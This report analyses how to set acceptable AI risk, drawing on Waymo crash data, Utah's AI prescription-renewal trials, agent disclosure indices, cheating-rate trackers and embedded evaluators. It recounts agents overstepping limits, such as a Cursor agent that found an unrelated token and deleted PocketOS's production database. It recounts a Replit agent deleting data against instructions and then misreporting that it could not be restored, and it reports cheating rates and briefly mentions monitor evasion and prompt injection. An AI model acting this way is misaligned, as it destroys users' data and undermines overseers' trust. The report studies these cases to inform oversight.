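The human crash rate also differs greatly between cities. After Waymo's adjustments, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A driverless car with a rate of 3 would be much safer than the average driver in San Francisco but more dangerous than the average driver in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are well below these, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix.

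### Why "safer than average" may not be enough

The average crash rate for human drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose one driver in 20 is often in that state, everybody drives the same distance, and those drivers have 40 per cent of the crashes. The other 19 then crash at about 63 per cent of the average rate. A driverless car that crashed 20 per cent less often than average would crash about 27 per cent more often than those 19 drivers.

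Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this by using a better driver as the baseline. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall. Waymo's reductions are large enough to pass the test in the example above. Waymo also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

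The British standard is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful drivers drive. Waymo uses a computer model of an alert, sober driver in its simulations, but being alert is only part of being careful. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, based on its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. But a careful driver might have been going slowly enough to stop. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously there at drop-off time.

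A single severe failure can also outweigh a good average safety record. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Many human drivers might have hit her too, but few would have kept driving with her under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

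Driverless cars can also repeat each other's mistakes, since a whole fleet runs much the same software. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. It had updated the whole fleet by mid-January, much faster than anyone could retrain 444 human drivers.

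Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In late 2025, Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. None would appear in a table of injuries, but Waymo recalled its software in December.

Who bears the risk also matters, because pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to share the road with driverless cars. So far they seem to benefit, as driverless cars have had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. But driverless cars can still injure people who would have been safe with a human driver, and the lower average is little comfort to them.

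The argument for accepting a car that is only slightly safer than the average human driver is that people also die during the wait for a better one. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that early deployment prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer car. This is a strong argument about total harm, but it leaves out who is hurt.

### When a car asks for help

Waymo's cars can contact remote staff in unusual situations. The staff give the car information about its surroundings, and the car continues to drive itself. If a car blocks an emergency scene, a police officer or firefighter can contact Waymo and drive the car away once the company has released it from autonomous mode.

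This arrangement works best when cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening. A company that relies on staff to handle exceptions therefore needs enough of them to meet peak demand, or a safe way for the system to manage without them.

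### How medical device makers weigh risk against benefit

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lets a manufacturer accept a larger risk if patients gain enough from the device. The manufacturer first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the risk from each hazard. It must reduce risks through safer design where it can, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings and training. The EU's AI Act sets a similar order.

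If a residual risk still fails the criteria and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. Benefit here means better health or better care, so the manufacturer can't count its own savings. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its use or abandon it. The manufacturer must also judge all the residual risks together and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

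Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans and alerts a specialist, but misses one stroke in ten. If a radiologist still reads every scan at the usual time, nine in ten stroke patients may get faster treatment, and the tenth is no worse off than without the program. If the hospital instead uses the program to decide which scans a radiologist reads at all, the tenth could go untreated. The manufacturer might reasonably accept the risk for the first use and rule out the second.

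ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk, but it ties the decision to a particular use and group of patients, which is much more precise than asking whether a general-purpose model benefits society.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic's trial began in January 2026 under an agreement that waived some of Utah's licensing rules for a year. It isn't clear whether the AI is a medical device. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think the federal Food and Drug Administration has authority over it, and that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

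The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits Doctronic's AI to renewing existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries. Most are for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but they also include blood thinners such as apixaban. Renewing a blood thinner could cause serious bleeding if the AI misses an interaction, but refusing the renewal also carries a risk, because a patient who runs out could have a stroke.

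The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. It must hand the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case falls outside the guidelines, or her condition suggests the drug may be causing harm. The patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

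Human review decreases in stages. Originally, a doctor had to approve the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state later changed this to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines and removed two drugs from the list. Without separate counts, 250 simple renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

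Utah has since approved similar trials, some of which specify how often doctors must agree with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) outlines the stages of Doctronic's trial, and the department gives the figures for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health (diagnoses and treats mild acne) |
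|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves in advance | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two doctors |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
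| Long-term checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

The rules for trials like Nolla's also specify when human review must resume. Any severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure must be reported to the regulator within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. Few companies that sell general-purpose agents have published a trigger this clear.

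In October, Utah approved three more trials of health AI that could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The reviewing doctors would agree with about 655 of these and want more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious.

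Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favourable figure of 97 per cent, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals the first had approved, they would probably have objected to some.

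Neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's 98 per cent requirement, if the state measured agreement in the same way. That requirement may be too strict. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so a second doctor might also fall short of 98 per cent.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged recommendations the AI had already made, so automation bias could have raised the agreement rate. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone are not enough evidence that the AI is safe to act independently. A doctor and an AI can both miss a worsening condition that the patient didn't mention.

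After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The sample is also small for the decision it supports. If doctors found no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 per 100,000 renewals. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error would lower that upper limit to about 0.24 per cent.

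The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was in place. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, which remained true in July. The state has since formed a working group with the board and begun an independent evaluation. Stanford Law School had noted that the original plan lacked such an evaluation.

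Responsibility becomes less clear once doctors stop approving each renewal. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, which gives the patient somebody to hold responsible but doesn't mean that anybody checked it. The agreement protects that doctor from state discipline if they only lend their name and have no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the state now requires companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for AI.

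### What general-purpose agents lack

Four conditions make it easier to set a limit in these fields, though Utah meets some of them only partly.

| Condition | Waymo | Utah's renewals | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Yes, injuries and airbag deployments | Partly, since harm may appear weeks later | Partly, since users may never notice a leak |
| Known human rate | Yes, for the average driver | Only how often doctors agree | Rarely |
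| Narrow task | Driving in selected areas | Renewing listed drugs | Almost anything a person can do on a computer |
| Regulator with data | Mandatory crash reports | Monthly reports and audits | Few reports on everyday harm |

Legislators could meet the last condition by requiring companies to report deleted data, unauthorised payments and leaks. The breadth of agents' work is a harder problem, because it has no common unit like the miles Waymo uses to calculate its crash rate. An agent may read 1,000 files for every one it deletes, so its failure rate per action would be low even if every deletion were wrong. A human failure rate for comparison is also hard to find, because people seldom record their mistakes at the same tasks.

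Some parts of an agent's work could meet all four conditions. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to £50. The shop can count wrong refunds, compare them with its staff's past errors and give a regulator the records. It could also copy Utah's stages, with staff approving the first 250 refunds, reviewing the next 1,000 after they are issued and then checking a sample. After a serious error, staff would go back to approving every refund. This would not show that the same agent could safely manage the shop's payroll.

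The shop would also have to decide what to do when the developer replaces the model. Waymo tests each new version before release. In Utah, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool without the scrutiny it first received. If the agent gets a new model every few months, the shop may have to start counting again before it has finished checking the previous one.

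## Do deployed agents match what companies say about them?

AI agents have no equivalent of the crash reports that driverless car companies must file. To check a company's claims about its agent, an outsider has to combine the company's publications with independent tests and accounts from users whose agents went wrong.

### What companies disclose about their agents

In the broadest survey of company disclosures, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents. In an earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of public information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

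Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. They chose general-purpose agents that the public could use, that needed little supervision, and that were either popular or made by a significant company. Twelve were chat products with tools, five were browser agents and 13 automated work inside businesses. For each agent, the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

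| Subject | What the Index found for 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Internal safety results | 25 disclose none |
| Outside testing | 23 have no public information, and 3 have documented tests |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 have one |
| Way to pause or stop the agent | 20 document one, and 4 that act autonomously do not |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 report some |

The Index records what companies disclose, and the researchers did not test any agent. A company may have run safety tests without publishing the results, and an agent may have a stop button that its documentation doesn't mention. But a customer who can't find the button in the instructions may not find it in an emergency. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so a firm whose invoicing agent started paying the wrong supplier might also have to shut down its customer-service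 agent.

Half of the agents come with a reference to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Those documents reveal little about whether a particular agent asks before deleting a file. Almost all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, often inside another company's product. That company chooses the agent's tools and permissions, and its customers may change them. Staufer and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should test each agent with the tools it actually uses.

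Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, shows how large the gap can be. It had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the Index, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but security researchers still found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025.

The Index covers the market as of 31 December 2025 and excludes agents that only write code or do other specialised work. OpenAI has since withdrawn one of the agents that had its own system card. Disclosure was very uneven. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety topics, while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI had information on only one. Customers therefore cannot assume that other companies publish results as detailed as those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

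### Who can stop a release?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than products. Its summer edition covers nine AI developers and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

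The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and this influences what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers who oppose such a ban have reason to give less weight to the overall grades. The institute also selected the panel, and it acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' own reports. On the American grading scale, where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

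Readers can check the findings on decision-making against the companies' policies, which makes these findings more useful than the grades. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement. They found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's framework does not name anyone with the authority to make them.

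The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. This would have limited benefit because the group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. Giving a veto to someone who does not answer to the chief executive would be a larger change.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". SaferAI's low scores for the companies' frameworks seem to support the reviewers' view, but the two assessments are not independent because the reviewers used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence.

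Anthropic later did more than its weakened promise required when it delayed training its next model in November. OpenAI has also changed its practice since the period the evidence covers. It had told the institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran alignment tests and restricted use for a period before allowing broad internal use. This addresses part of the criticism, but OpenAI's own tests don't replace outside ones.

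### What cheating rates can and cannot show

Policies and grades do not show how an agent behaves when breaking a rule would help it finish a task. In early December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

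Testers have to decide what counts as cheating, and rates based on different definitions are not comparable. In separate tests published in July, the UK's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. That definition covers both opening a forbidden answer file and breaking into another company's server, although the harm is very different. The institute used an AI monitor to find cases and treated its totals as minimums because the monitor could miss some. A model that hid its cheating well would appear to cheat less in such a test.

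An average over 25 scenarios can also hide which scenarios an agent cheats in. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, almost the same as Fable 5.2. An agent that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario would get the same score. A customer could avoid the first agent's cheating by not using it for one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second agent. On the same assumption, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8 per cent, so its cheating is not confined to a few unusual situations.

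These figures measure how often agents cheat in tests that give them a chance to, whereas many everyday tasks offer none. Suppose one ordinary task in 200 offers a chance to cheat, and agents take those chances as often as they did in the tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash would then cheat in about one ordinary task in 320, and GPT-6.2 Astra in one in 25,000. If one task in 20 offered a chance, both rates would be ten times as high. The large gap between the models probably matters in practice, but the tracker cannot show how often ordinary tasks offer a chance to cheat.

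The two Google models also show why a company's policy is a weak guide to its products. One cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. A business that chose the cheaper model because it trusted Google's safety framework could get a very different agent from the one it expected.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in tests like these and advertises pre-release testing to leading AI developers in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Selling to the companies it ranks could make it reluctant to give them low scores, but low scores could also help it sell more tests. A second group could run the same scenarios to check whether either incentive affected the results.

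### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, made by another company and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the following 30 hours in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

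The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where programmers try out changes. It found that a credential did not match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for the access token it needed to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token also let its holder delete storage volumes, including those in production. The agent sent one deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry records disruption to the company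 and its car-rental customers.

| Where a control could have applied | What it should have done | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Ask the user before an irreversible deletion | The command reached Railway |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stay within the staging task and use only the credentials provided for it | The model searched for another token and used it |
| Railway | Limit the token to domains, and delay or confirm the deletion | The token worked on production, and the deletion was immediate |
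| PocketOS | Keep the token out of the agent's reach and a current backup elsewhere | The agent found the token, and the attached backups went with the database |

Auto mode's check in Claude Code could have stopped this at either the search for another credential or the deletion. But PocketOS was using Claude inside Cursor, so a customer who chose the model for Anthropic's safety reputation did not get that protection.

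An approval prompt from Cursor might not have saved the database either. Many users turn these prompts off, and someone who expected a change to staging could easily have approved the deletion. Railway was better placed to prevent the loss because its software could identify the volume as production without inferring anyone's intent.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced this on 27 April. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway also introduced new guardrails and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, which had evidently not covered the command the agent used. A 48-hour delay would have given Crane enough time to cancel the deletion, since he discovered the loss and wrote about it within 30 hours. It would also protect customers from a careless employee or another company's agent. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have announced a change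 in response to the incident.

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it". He has an interest in blaming others, because his own company left a powerful token where the agent could find it. But he seems to have had good reason to think a token made for managing domains could not delete a database.

In an earlier incident, in July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. In response, Replit began automatically separating its customers' development and production databases. PocketOS also had separate environments, but the token worked in both.

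These two cases show which controls failed, but not how often agents delete databases. Nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent hit a similar obstacle and stopped, and someone who loses a hobby project is less likely to make the news than a company with customers. Railway could still fix a token with too many permissions after one incident, without knowing how often the problem would recur.

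### What can evaluators inside the companies see and publish?

Outsiders usually learn about a failure only after it happens. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let some independent evaluators work inside the companies, where they can look for problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

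Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

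OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. The terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have published are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
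|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Began in October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope, including some unreleased models and training records | A few models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and selected evaluations |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
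| What the evaluator can disclose about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether important findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilot will lead to something broader. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange deeper access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

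The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. Apollo Research's terms may help, because Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the company's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work an essential part of the agreement.

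Apollo Research also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. But if an engineer mentioned that staff often ignored an alert, Apollo might have to find evidence in the records before it could publish that. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

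Money and purpose matter as well as access. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and must approve participating staff. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work could still make the models safer, but it does less to help the public judge OpenAI's claims.

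METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much redaction can limit what an evaluator publishes, even when it has good access. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of most of the evidence it found most informative.

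On 27 November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk METR was trying to assess. But the full report could still be shown in confidence to a public body with the necessary expertise. An arrangement like the one for companies' own reports to the EU's AI Office would let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator examine the reasoning.

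The embedded evaluators' published plans mostly cover how models behave during training, tests and use inside the companies. They do not include counting customers who lose files or money to agents. Even METR's access at Anthropic would not necessarily reveal why a token worked at Railway, because no single company controls the whole system.

### Where commitments and evidence can be compared

Vague safety claims are another obstacle, besides limited access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. An evaluator can check whether a company published a report on time, but cannot check whether a risk is "low" until the company defines the term. The commitments below vary widely in how easily they can be checked.

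| Stated commitment or claim | Available evidence | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | It published reports in February and August 2026 | Agree |
| Auto mode is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through prompts | The check blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did | Agree, on Anthropic's own evidence |
| Anthropic will not veto METR's reports | METR published its conclusions and disclosed heavy redactions | Agree, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence |
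| OpenAI will give evaluators employee-level access | Transluce has narrower access and cannot publish results on internal-only models | Differ so far |
| GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI's tests support this, but the AI Security Institute saw more malicious behaviour outside the exercise than from earlier models | Differ, mainly where the limits were unstated |
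| Railway delays deletions by 48 hours | An agent deleted PocketOS's live database immediately | Differed in April, before Railway broadened the policy |
| OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI publishes many test results but no acceptable level of risk | Cannot be compared |
| Google DeepMind releases a model only after a governance body accepts its safety case | The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body could stop a release without executives' agreement | Cannot be compared |
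| OpenAI tells the police about imminent and credible threats to others | It made more than 200 referrals in three months but has not published its detailed criteria | Cannot be compared |
| xAI's models must be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test | Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, which is a different test | Cannot be compared |
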